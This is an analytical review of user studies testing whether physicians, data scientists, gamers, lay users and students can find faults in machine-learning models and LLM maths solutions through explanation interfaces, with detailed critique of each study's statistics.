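The Karlsruhe researchers planted no defect in their classifier, and their tool would have made some defects hard to find. For example, the bank's model rejects the loan applicant at her current income of 38,000, would approve her at 48,000, and would reject her again at 60,000. A counterfactual search returns 48,000, the nearest income that changes the decision. It never returns 60,000, because the model rejects her there too. Adjusting the weights doesn't help, because they determine which features change, not whether the search continues past the first approval.

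A loan officer could find this fault by starting from an approved applicant who earns 55,000. The smallest change that leads to a rejection might then be a raise of 5,000, which should alarm the officer. The students in Karlsruhe could not search in this direction because all ten of their cases started in class 0.

Control over the search is an advantage for finding another kind of defect, a model's reliance on a feature it should not use. An auditor who suspects that a lending model uses postcodes can exclude every feature except the postcode. If the tool still finds a counterfactual, the postcode alone can change the decision. Similarly, a student could exclude A, B and C, and an error message would suggest that D and E did not matter. Only the user-controlled group could set up this check on purpose. Yet on the question of which features influence F, that group averaged 3.52 points, compared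 with 3.86 in the fixed group and 3.95 in the random group, differences that could easily be due to chance.

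## A heartbeat classifier and a game-playing agent: experts looking for faults

Most people in the admissions and counterfactual experiments were novices, and nobody asked them to look for faults. People in the apartment study needed a standard outside the model to notice its mistakes, and experts already have one. A physician knows what a heartbeat should look like and an experienced player knows the rules of a game, so they should be better able to see where a model goes wrong.

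### Physicians and a heartbeat classifier

In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied 11 physicians and three medical students as they used a model that classifies single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram. The model labels each beat as normal, supraventricular ectopic (an extra beat that starts above the heart's lower chambers), ventricular ectopic (an extra beat that starts in the lower chambers) or fusion (a mixture of ventricular ectopic and normal).

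The model had a defect that didn't show up in its overall accuracy. It classified 98.3% of test beats correctly, but 89% of all beats were normal. It was right only about 70% of the time on supraventricular and fusion beats, which made up 2.7% and 0.8% of the data. The researchers told participants that the model performed well overall.

Each participant used three interfaces. The baseline, a feature-importance display, showed the predicted class, its probability, and highlights on the parts of the waveform that most influenced the prediction.

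Another interface showed the beat's nearest neighbours. The model's last hidden layer turns every beat into 32 numbers, and beats that the model treats alike get similar numbers. The software found the 50 training beats with the closest numbers, counted how many belonged to each class, and drew their waveforms on top of one another. If the waveforms line up and the labels agree, the model has probably seen many beats like this one. Scattered waveforms or mixed labels are a reason to doubt its prediction.

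The third interface added an editor to the neighbours. Participants could stretch, compress, amplify or dampen a beat, or any part of it, and watch the neighbours change. The researchers chose these four operations with a cardiologist so that users could test medical ideas, such as whether the model would still classify a wider beat as abnormal. The editor changes the input, unlike tools that let practitioners switch a vision model's internal features.

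### What the physicians noticed

The model classified one supraventricular beat as normal because most of its neighbours were normal. A physician compared the normal neighbours with the supraventricular ones and saw that only the normal ones had a P-wave, a small bump that appears when the heart's upper chambers activate. The beat itself had no P-wave, so the physician correctly overruled the model.

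All 14 participants said they gave a prediction less weight when the neighbours' curves varied a lot. With feature importance, however, seven people leaned towards the right answer and then talked themselves into a wrong prediction. One physician was about to call a beat abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and then found features of the waveform that seemed to justify that classification.

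| Interface | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 64% | 73% |
| Nearest neighbours | 70% | 48% |
| Nearest neighbours and editor | 67% | 50% |

With feature importance, participants accepted wrong predictions slightly more often than correct ones. The neighbours reduced this overreliance, but the editor did not reduce it further. So the improvement seems to have come from seeing different information, not from being able to change the input.

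These percentages are imprecise because each participant saw only four wrong predictions per interface. Judging by the spread between participants, the true benefit of the neighbours could be anywhere from about 5 to 45 percentage points, and the editor could have raised or lowered acceptance by up to 20 points. Participants also always used the editor last, after practising on the other interfaces. The study can show how physicians reason with these displays, but it gives only a rough idea of how much they help.

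Wrong predictions were also unusually common in the study, at one in three compared with one in 59 on the test set. A physician who used the neighbours on 1,000 ordinary beats and behaved as in the study would doubt about 9 wrong predictions and 295 correct ones. In practice she would probably doubt fewer correct predictions, because most ordinary beats are normal and easier to judge.

### What the editor added

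Ten participants used the editor to test a hypothesis. One physician thought the model had classified a beat as ventricular because it was narrow, and predicted that stretching the beat would move the neighbours towards normal. It did, and the physician became more confident in the model's answer.

This may be evidence of a defect in the model's reasoning, although Suresh and colleagues present it as a successful check. Another participant said that the main spike of a ventricular beat should be broad, as textbooks also teach. The first physician may have meant the length of the whole beat. But if the remark was about the spike, the physician had the rule backwards, and the model's following it should have been alarming. The edit showed that the model behaved as the physician expected, but it didn't test whether that expectation was medically sound.

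The editor also exposed the model's real defect, though hardly anyone recognised it. Five participants made edits whose results they could not explain. Typically, they expected a change to produce one of the abnormal classes, but the neighbours became more normal instead. The training data contained too few abnormal beats of some kinds for the model to represent them well. Participants sensibly relied on the model less in these cases, but it did not occur to them that the training data might be the cause. They understood the problem once the researchers explained it afterwards.

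One medical student came close to finding a fault in the model. After small edits to a beat changed the model's prediction from supraventricular to normal, the student began to doubt that the model could tell those two classes apart. The test results support this suspicion, which concerns a whole class of beats rather than one prediction.

Medical knowledge could also make the defect harder to see. One physician found it reasonable that ventricular beats appeared among the neighbours of a fusion beat, because a fusion beat is partly ventricular. But the model had also trained on only about 650 fusion beats, compared with more than 70,000 normal ones. The physician could not tell from the display whether the neighbours were mixed because the case was hard or because the model was badly trained.

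The students often did not use the editor because they did not know what to test. Kölmel and colleagues warned that novices might have the same problem with sliders. Suresh and colleagues suggested that software could generate counterfactuals as starting points, which physicians could then judge and edit.

### Data scientists who accepted what the charts showed

Expertise in machine learning does not guarantee that people will find faults either. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues altered census data from 1994 and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They gave 11 data scientists the data, a model and static charts that explained the model. Participants could also explore the data with their own code.

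The researchers had prepared six issues that data scientists face in their daily work, and participants identified 2.5 of them on average. This average overstates what they noticed unprompted. Ten people recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model, but the researchers had asked directly about both points.

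The other four issues were flaws in the data:

| Flaw | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Three different names for federal employees | 1 |

Participants therefore found only a quarter of these flaws, even though a question directed them to each affected feature and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding a flaw.

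The false ages belonged to people with high incomes, so the model's predictions jumped at age 38. One participant noticed that 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and did not know why, but concluded that it "makes sense" because the explanation clearly showed it. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for use and were no more likely to voice suspicions. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model's readiness above the midpoint of the scale. Fewer than 6% could accurately explain what the scores on any of the charts meant.

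Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested whether interactive tools would make practitioners more careful. Their preregistered experiment had 119 practitioners and used the same census data with two of the flaws. Two groups got static charts, one got Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard, and one got Google's What-If Tool; the last two tools allow what-if editing. A control group got no explanation tool and had to write or find code, with optional hints. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

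| Groups | Correct answers | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 59% | 20 | 4.2 |
| Static charts (two groups) | 42–44% | 4–5 | 3.3–3.5 |
| Interactive tools (two groups) | 41–42% | 3–5 | 4.5–4.7 |

The interactive tools took more effort than the static charts and produced no better answers. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would be right 40% of the time, and people did barely better than that with any of the four tools. Many chose a wrong answer that looked right at a glance on the charts, so they were not picking at random.

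The control group may have done better because it spent about 15 minutes longer on the questions. If so, the tools did harm by letting people stop early. The scores measure objective understanding, not fault detection, but the two were weakly related. People with more correct answers were more inclined to think that the data contained errors.

### A set procedure for reviewing a game agent

If people stop too early when they explore freely, a procedure might keep them looking. The US Army developed the after-action review to assess soldiers' decisions after an exercise. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, tested a version for AI systems, which has seven steps:

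1. A facilitator explains the domain, such as the rules of a game.
2. The facilitator explains what the AI agent is trying to achieve.
3. For one decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen.
4. The assessor describes what did happen.
5. The assessor explains why it happened.
6. The assessor records what she has learned from this decision, and the review returns to step 3 for the next one.
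7. At the end, the assessor draws general lessons from all the decisions.

Participants in earlier studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues said the process helped them organise their thoughts. The 2022 experiment was the first to compare people who used the process with people who did not.

The agent played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which two sides buy buildings that produce troops and try to destroy each other's bases. It had learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. To choose a move, it listed promising actions, predicted the opponent's replies and the resulting board positions, looked one more round ahead, and estimated its chance of winning from each position.

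The explanation showed part of this search as a tree, so a player could check the agent's predictions against the rules. In one prediction, the opponent had two "immortals", a type of troop, although its only suitable building could produce just one per round. In another, a damaged base regained its health, which the rules do not allow.

The 65 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken an AI course. They all knew that the agent would lose and that their task was to find problems in its decisions. They examined the same two decisions with the same explanations, which contained ten faults in total. Before each decision, everyone predicted what the agent would do.

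| | With the review (33 people) | Without it (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After watching the decision | Said what the agent did, why, and what they would change | Said what the agent did |
| Moving through the explanation | Finished one row of the tree before starting another | Moved freely between rows |
| Reporting a problem | Marked and described it, explained it, suggested a change and could label it | Marked and described it |

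Participants earned half the credit for a fault by marking the right place and half by describing it correctly.

| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the credit for all ten faults | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 17.9% | 11.6% |

People who used the review thus earned credit equivalent to finding 2.3 faults, about three times the 0.8 in the other group. A larger share of their reports was also correct, so they did not find more faults just by reporting everything, although the difference in that share was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Khanna and colleagues write that these participants were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

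The low share of correct reports partly reflects the scoring. Participants who reported the same fault twice got credit once, and sensible criticisms that were not among the ten faults got none. Still, participants in both groups missed most of the faults, even though the researchers had enlarged nine of the ten to make them easier to see. Nobody without the review found the tenth, a prediction with one marine too few.

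People who used the review also spent significantly longer on both decisions, so the extra time might explain some of the gain. They did not report a heavier workload, but about a fifth of participants did not fill in the workload questionnaire. The review combined extra questions, a fixed order of work and labels, so the experiment cannot show which of these helped. People whose labels referred to the game, to counting or to AI concepts tended to find more faults, but they may already have understood more.

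### Free exploration or a set procedure?

Of these studies, only the game experiment compared a set procedure with freer inspection. Both groups received the same explanations, so the procedure's advantage cannot come from additional information about the agent. Participants without the review could choose the order in which they read the tree, but neither group could alter the game to see how the agent would respond. The result therefore supports using a set procedure to inspect an explanation, but not necessarily to probe a model.

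A procedure could still help people probe a model, because it can supply questions they would not think to ask. The physician who stretched the beat might have done better if told to write down the result they expected on medical grounds before looking at the model's answer, and then to try an edit that should not change the class. Such instructions would at least have given the medical students a starting point.

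However, the hardest part of looking for faults is often knowing where to look, and the researchers did this for their participants. They chose two decisions that contained faults and cut the tree down to a part that included all ten faults. An assessor with a new agent would face many decisions without faults and might spend hours examining the wrong ones. Free exploration lets an expert who already has a suspicion go straight to a likely weakness.

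For a small study, researchers joined two agents to make a driving agent that switched from ordinary driving to a different behaviour when triggered, for example by being in a certain lane below another car. *ASQ-IT* (2023) describes how eight people could ask for clips of the agent in situations they specified, while five watched a fixed video summary. A later version of the paper, *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), reports that those who could ask for clips were more successful at finding the fault and felt more in control. They could test each trigger on a list of possibilities, whereas people with the fixed summary mostly guessed from what appeared most often. Thirteen people are too few to show how large the advantage is, but the results suggest that free probing works better when people start with hypotheses to test.

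Nobody seems to have repeated Khanna and colleagues' comparison in 2025 or 2026. Recent work has concentrated on building tools. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) adds synchronised video replays and a language model that answers questions, so that someone who sees an AI teammate chopping more wood than needed can ask why. *AgentStepper* (2026) presents an interactive debugger for software-writing agents and a study in which twelve people looked for bugs with either the debugger or conventional methods. The study compared tools, so it cannot show whether having a procedure to follow would help people find more bugs with the same debugger.

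## A bike-rental forecaster: asking a chatbot where a model fails

People who don't know where to look for a model's faults could ask a chatbot. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested whether this helps people name the regions where a model fails. Theirs is one of the few experiments to score this directly. The researchers knew the correct answers because they had caused the failures themselves.

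### How the researchers made the defect

The model predicted how many bikes a rental service would rent out in a given hour, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. It used features that anyone can reason about, such as temperature, wind speed, humidity, season and time of day.

To introduce defects, Kruschel and colleagues trained the forecaster on a random fraction of the data. Its average error rose from about 80 rentals to about 130, and it learned implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. When only a few windy hours remain in the data, two or three unusually busy ones can produce such a pattern. The defect in the heartbeat classifier had a similar cause.

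The forecaster was an explainable boosting machine, which gives each feature its own curve. The curve shows how much each value of the feature adds to or subtracts from the forecast, and the model sums these contributions. Participants saw the curves, so they were looking at the model's actual workings rather than an approximation.

Here is an invented forecast for one windy afternoon, from a version trained on little data and a version trained on all of it.

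| | Little data | All data |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 190 | 190 |
| 5 p.m. on a working day | +220 | +230 |
| 24 °C | +60 | +50 |
| Wind of 50 km/h | +40 | −60 |
| Forecast | 510 | 410 |

If customers actually hired 400 bikes, a user of the first version learns that its forecast was 110 too high. She can't tell from this one case which curve caused the error. She could find out by comparing several windy hours, or by noticing that the wind curve goes up where she would expect it to go down.

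Kruschel and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to define the errors. They trained a second model on the full data and counted the regions where the two models differed most as errors. Each of the eight questions had six options, and the correct one was an interval where the model made a substantial error. In the invented example, the correct answer for wind speed would be the interval containing 50 km/h.

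This answer key has two weaknesses. The better model is wrong by about 80 rentals on average, so a participant who spots a fault that both models share gets no credit. A region can also count as an error without looking odd. If warm weather adds 50 rentals and the weaker model predicts that it adds 150, the curve still rises with temperature, as most people would expect.

### Two groups with the same curves

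The 42 participants came from the online platform Prolific. All had at least a year of work experience and made decisions in their jobs, for example in marketing or operations. One group could type questions to a chatbot, which used an OpenAI language model and could query the forecaster. The other group had a fixed set of written questions and answers about how to read the curves. The researchers drew this set from questions people asked in a pretest and from topics the chatbot was designed to cover.

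That is a demanding comparison for a chatbot, because the written answers already covered the common questions and the curves showed how the model worked. The chatbot's main advantage was applying this information to whichever case the user was looking at.

The researchers told everyone that the model was imperfect. Participants then worked through 16 practice cases. For each case, they saw the model's forecast and the curves, entered their own forecast and learned how far off both forecasts were. They could use the chatbot or the written answers throughout this phase.

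In the final test, participants forecast rentals for new cases without feedback and could earn a bonus of up to £8 for accuracy. They then answered eight questions about how the model behaves and the eight about where it fails. They had no help with any of this, so the scores reflect what they had learned rather than how well they could look things up.

| | Chatbot | Written answers | For comparison |
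|---|---|---|---|
| Error regions named correctly | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.17 by guessing |
| Model understanding | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 by guessing |
| Average forecast error, in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Both groups missed most of the error regions, getting about 2.6 of the eight questions right, compared with 1.3 expected from guessing. Someone who knew a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest would get about the same score.

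Even this comparison with random guessing may overstate how much people learned about the model. Someone who had never seen it might suspect that it fails in storms or severe cold because such hours are rare, and could beat one in six on that basis alone. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate what people learned about the model from what they already knew about cycling.

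Participants forecast rentals much better than the model did, although they could name only a third of its error regions. A person can improve on the model without knowing where it fails, for example by averaging its forecast with their own guess so that some of the errors cancel out. The bonus also rewarded accurate forecasts, not naming errors, so participants had little reason to work out where the model failed.

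### How large a benefit could the study have missed?

The published test statistic makes it possible to estimate the uncertainty around the difference of 0.03 in naming error regions. The statistic, t = 0.60, is the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error is 0.03 ÷ 0.60 = 0.05. With about 38 degrees of freedom, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.02 standard errors in each direction:

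0.03 ± 2.02 × 0.05, or from about −0.07 to 0.13

On a test of eight questions, the chatbot could therefore have lowered people's scores by about half a correct answer or raised them by a whole one. The averages are rounded to two decimal places, so the true interval could be up to a third narrower or wider.

The group with written answers scored only 0.14 above chance, so an improvement of 0.13, or about one answer in eight, would almost double that margin.

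Kruschel and colleagues write that, because the effect they observed was small, they would not expect even a much larger sample to change the result substantially. A larger sample would give a similar result if the true effect is close to 0.03, but the interval from 42 people does not establish that it is. If the groups were equal in size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.14 and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. To detect a difference of 0.03 as reliably, the researchers would need about 450 people in each group.

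The study does make a very large benefit unlikely. If the chatbot had helped people name two more regions out of eight, the result would almost certainly have been different.

The other two measures are just as uncertain. By the same calculation, the effect on model understanding could be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.15. The chatbot group's forecasts could have been anywhere from 10 rentals more accurate to 15 less accurate.

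### Why the chatbot may not have helped

Participants spent an average of 74 minutes on the study but made only modest use of the available help. Kruschel and colleagues suspect this is one reason the chatbot made no measurable difference. If so, the experiment shows the effect of giving people access to a chatbot, which a company would want to know before adding one to a product. It provides much less evidence about what people would learn if they asked the chatbot many questions.

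People may also not have known what to ask. The medical students who left the heartbeat editor alone had this problem, and a chat window gives even fewer hints than an editor with four buttons. A user has to notice that the wind curve rises before she can ask why, and a chatbot that only answers questions will not point it out to her.

The two groups scored similarly. Because the study had no group without assistance, this could mean that both kinds of help were equally useful or that neither added anything to the curves and the feedback.

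The practice cases were also unusual. The researchers chose eight that the model forecast well and eight that it forecast badly, taking the bad ones from the regions that later counted as errors. They wanted people to see enough errors in the time available, but they note that this may have distorted people's impression of the model's reliability. The selection should not have favoured either group. But with an ordinary run of forecasts, both groups would have seen much less evidence of the defects and probably found fewer of them.

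Kruschel and colleagues present these results as preliminary. In the full study, they plan to include a group without assistance and a more realistic share of errors. They also plan to test a black-box model, whose workings users cannot see. A chatbot might be more useful with that model because users would have no curves to read.

### Earlier experiments that favoured dialogue

Three earlier experiments found clear benefits from dialogue, but none of them asked people to find where a model fails.

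In the income experiment by Mindlin and colleagues, the question menu's advantage over the full report appeared only in the final test, not in the ten predictions people made during the learning phase, each soon after seeing an explanation.

The researchers did not distinguish between the model's correct and incorrect predictions. As in the apartment experiments, a participant could therefore predict a wrong output without realising it was wrong.

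*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* came closer to testing fault detection. Its 120 participants saw five pictures that three image classifiers had labelled identically. They had to decide from the explanations alone which classifier would be most accurate on new pictures. The explanations marked the parts of each picture that had influenced the label, either by outlining regions (a method called LIME) or with a heat map (Grad-CAM).

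Half the participants then discussed an explanation with a human expert they believed was a chatbot. The others had 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, to read the explanation on their own. Everyone then repeated the task.

| Share of correct choices | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outlined regions, conversation | 38% | 53% |
| Outlined regions, reading | 37% | 40% |
| Heat map, conversation | 82% | 92% |
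| Heat map, reading | 81% | 79% |

In one example, the best classifier recognised a Siamese cat by its head and body, while a weaker one also relied on the background. Relying on the background is a possible defect, because the classifier may fail when the background changes. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen pictures for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation, so people only had to pick the explanation that looked most reasonable. That would not always work outside the experiment. People also had three classifiers to compare, whereas someone checking a single model has to decide whether its behaviour is wrong with nothing to compare it to.

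In a conversation, an expert can clear up misunderstandings that a fixed text often doesn't address. Several participants thought that the heat map recorded the animals' body heat, and one wondered how a picture could show heat at all. The experts had not expected this, so they would probably not have addressed it in a written explanation, but they could clear it up once someone asked. People who read on their own had no such help, but the bike-rental participants without a chatbot did, because the written answers they were given covered questions that others had already asked. This may partly explain why dialogue made a difference in one experiment and not in the other. A human expert may also have been more helpful than a chatbot.

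Conversation also raised people's trust in the explanation methods, from 4.2 to 4.9 out of 7 for the outlined regions and from 4.4 to 5.2 for the heat map. The researchers did not examine whether this trust was misplaced. Later experiments on loan decisions tested whether chatbots make people follow wrong advice.

### Looking up answers with TalkToModel

The largest gains came from an experiment in which people could use the tool while they answered. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. TalkToModel uses a language model to turn a user's question into a command. For example, a question about the three most important features for people older than 35 becomes "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". The system then runs the command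 and puts the result into a ready-made sentence.

The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each used TalkToModel to answer five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model and the dashboard to answer five similar ones. They could also say they could not determine the answer.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
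|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: answers correct | 62.5% | 100% |

If unanswered questions count as wrong, the healthcare workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Both they and the machine-learning group were also faster with TalkToModel, taking a median of 76 seconds per question compared with 159 with the dashboard. Of the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future, compared with 54% of the machine-learning group. One person in the machine-learning group said they would "almost always rather look at the data myself".

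Most of the questions were about a single fact, such as where age ranked among the important features for patient 188. Almost half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features. To answer these, they had to open the right tab, select the right patient and sort a list. TalkToModel saved them these steps. This advantage makes it easier to get answers out of the system, but it doesn't show that people understand the model better afterwards.

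One question in each set did ask how many errors of a particular kind the model had made, such as how many people it had wrongly predicted to have diabetes. An auditor can learn from the answer how often the model makes that mistake, but not which patients it tends to get wrong.

The most recent comparison is also about looking up answers. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept TalkToModel's explanations and replaced the part that handles the conversation with a newer language model. Thirty lay users tried both versions on the diabetes data. Of the questions they answered, they got 92.1% right with the new version and 59.0% with the original. The questions covered facts about the data, individual predictions, important features and what would happen if one value changed, but not where the model fails.

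The 59% is far below the 92% that healthcare workers had achieved with the original TalkToModel. Different participants may explain some of the gap, but Nguyen and colleagues also included questions that depended on earlier turns in the conversation, which the original system handles poorly. In one of their examples, a user asked what would happen if a patient's glucose were 50 and then asked, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel left the glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105, and reported that the model would predict diabetes.

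Such a mistake could lead someone probing a model through a chatbot to conclude that the prediction flips when glucose rises to 105, and to report a sensitivity the model does not have. With an editable form, she would see which value she had changed. The newer version interpreted this follow-up correctly, but in separate tests 6% to 9% of its replies were not fully supported by the output they described. An apparent defect found in a chat therefore needs checking against the model itself.

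### Asking directly for the model's mistakes

TalkToModel can answer the question the bike-rental participants struggled with. A user can ask which types of patient the model usually gets wrong, and the system searches the data for groups with many errors. In an example from Slack and colleagues, it found a group of 53 patients over 30, defined by body mass index, glucose and a family-history score, for whom the model was wrong 62.3% of the time. No question in their experiment required this function, so it does not show whether people would think to use the function or interpret the results correctly.

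The same reply listed a group in which the model was wrong every time, but that group had only two patients. Two errors could easily be chance, and a user who looked only at the percentages would start with the wrong group.

The search also needs cases with known outcomes from the region where the model fails. The reduced data that the bike-rental model trained on has few windy hours, so someone who searched only that data might miss the fault in the wind curve. Someone who looks at the curve can see that it rises in strong wind, which is suspicious even without more data.

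## Mathematics answers: finding the wrong step

Language models usually write out their working when they solve mathematics problems, so a person checking an answer can decide whether the solution is right and, if it isn't, which step is wrong. This is a narrower job than that of the bike-rental participants, who had to say where a forecaster fails in general. A single mistake is not yet a defect, but people have to catch individual mistakes before they can show that a model habitually confuses hours with minutes.

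*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the layout of a solution makes its errors easier to find. The researchers analysed the answers of 125 university students, who had all taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school. The problems came from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote solutions of four to seven steps, and the researchers had it put a deliberate error into most of them.

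Each student checked ten solutions in one of four formats:

- **Plain text:** the working as ordinary sentences.
- **Stepped text:** short blocks that appear one at a time, with buttons to go forwards and back.
- **Pseudo-code:** lines that each calculate a variable, as in a computer program, with buttons to run through them in order.
- **Graph:** boxes for the numbers and arrows for the operations, which appear step by step from left to right.

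### The same mistake as text and as a graph

The planted errors were of nine types, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, define and illustrate. In one of their examples, Tony goes to a shop four miles away on Sunday, Tuesday and Thursday. He walks at 2 miles per hour on Sunday and runs at 10 miles per hour on the other two days. The question is how many minutes he takes on average. In plain text, a faulty solution goes roughly like this:

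1. On Sunday he takes 4 ÷ 2 = 2 hours.
2. That is 2 × 60 = 120 minutes.
3. On each weekday he takes 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 hours.
4. That is 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes.
5. In total he takes 140 + 24 + 24 = 188 minutes.
6. On average he takes 188 ÷ 3, or about 63 minutes.

The correct average is 56 minutes. Step 5 uses 140 where step 2 found 120, an error that Li and colleagues call a contradictory step. It is easy to miss because 140 + 24 + 24 is 188, so a student who only checks the sums will accept the solution. To find the error, she has to remember the result of step 2 or look back at it. Step 6 is wrong only because it uses the total from step 5, so a student who names step 6 has not found the source of the error.

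A graph of this solution would start with boxes for the distance and the two speeds. One chain of arrows would lead to 120 minutes and another to 24 minutes, and both would then lead to the box for the total. When that box appears, the student sees arrows from 120 and 24 leading to a sum that begins with 140. She still has to notice the mismatch, but she doesn't have to search for the numbers to compare.

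The graph would help less with other errors. If the last step were 168 ÷ 3 = 55, every arrow would be correct, and she would have to do the division herself to find the mistake.

### A score that constant suspicion would beat

| Format | Judged correctly as right or wrong | Wrong step named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
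| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |
| For comparison: always "wrong", step picked at random | 90% | 14–25% | – |

Participants were significantly better at both judging solutions and naming the wrong step with each interactive format than with plain text. No two formats differed significantly in how long participants took.

The last row is the calculated score for someone who answers "wrong" every time without reading anything. Nine of each student's ten solutions contained an error, one of each type, so that person would judge 90% correctly, which is higher than any group's score. We therefore can't tell from the percentages for judging solutions whether the graph made students better at recognizing errors or just more likely to answer "wrong".

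Graph users caught more of the errors. On average, they judged 8.56 of the ten solutions correctly, compared with 7.35 for plain-text users. Only one of the ten solutions was correct, so graph users must have caught between 84% and 95% of the nine wrong ones, and plain-text users between 71% and 82%. But a student who has become more suspicious of every solution will also catch more errors.

Naming the wrong step is stronger evidence than calling a solution wrong, because a student can't do it just by distrusting every solution. A student who calls every solution wrong and picks a step at random will be right one time in four on a four-step solution and one time in seven on a seven-step solution. Graph users correctly identified the wrong step 85% of the time. It is unclear whether these percentages count wrong solutions that students accepted as correct. If they don't, students located fewer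 of the planted errors than the table suggests, but every interactive format still did better than plain text.

The experiment provides much less evidence about false alarms, in which students reject a correct solution. Each student saw one correct solution, which gives about 31 answers per format. If the true false-alarm rate were around 20%, two formats would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before the difference could be distinguished from chance. The experiment could therefore have missed a format that made students reject many more correct solutions.

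Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They argue that a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions, nine right and nine wrong, and would have tired the students. But the test would need that many only if every student had to see every type of error. The researchers could have given each student five correct solutions and five wrong ones, and spread the nine types of error across the group.

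### How firm are the numbers?

The researchers compared the four groups with a test that ranks everyone's results and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. The paper reports the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for judging solutions, naming the wrong step and time. Three different sets of results would almost never produce the same value to two decimals, so at least two of these are probably copying errors.

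As a rough check, the published comparisons between pairs of groups imply a value of about 13 for judging solutions and at least 17 for naming the step, if the groups were equal in size. The printed value thus seems to belong to judging solutions, and the evidence for naming the step may be stronger than the paper states. The value for time is hard to believe, because the averages differed by at most seven seconds while times within each group had a spread of about 40 seconds. The paper also reports a U statistic of 300.8 for naming the step, which is impossible because U can only be a whole or half number. None of this overturns the main result, but somebody should recompute it from the raw data.

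The researchers also compared the formats on each type of error separately and found no significant difference for any type. They conclude that the benefit extends across types of error, but there are too few answers to support that. Each student saw one error of each type, so these comparisons also rest on about 31 answers per format, and a gain from 73% to 86% would usually not be significant. The graph might help a great deal with contradictory steps and not at all with bad arithmetic, and this experiment would probably not have shown it.

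### What changed besides the buttons

The three new formats barely meet the definition of an interactive explanation used so far. Students could page through the working, but they could not ask why Tony's Sunday trip took 140 minutes or change his speed to see how the answer changed. The experiment therefore tested the presentation of a fixed explanation and did not test probing.

The new formats also differed from plain text in several ways at once. They put the problem and the working side by side, summarised the key quantities and gave each variable its own colour. The summary alone could expose some errors, such as a step that used a running speed of 20 when the summary listed 10. A group given a static graph, or plain text plus the summary, would have shown how much the buttons contributed. The pseudo-code results offer a small clue about this. Unlike the other two formats, pseudo-code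 did not reveal the working one step at a time, yet its users did about as well as those with stepped text.

The colours probably don't explain the gain. Zhou and colleagues took the idea from *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), short for "Highlighted Chain of Thought". In that method, the language model highlights key facts in the question and the places in its answer that use them. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers, either with or without the highlights, and had at most two minutes per answer. The answers came from a pool with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.

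| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Seconds per answer | 47 | 62 |

Students with highlights were quicker but caught fewer of the wrong answers. Based on the published spreads, and assuming equal-sized groups, the true drop is probably between 4 and 30 percentage points, while the small gain on right answers could be due to chance. The colours in the mathematics formats may work differently because they follow variables through a calculation, but this result gives little support to the idea that colour helps people find errors.

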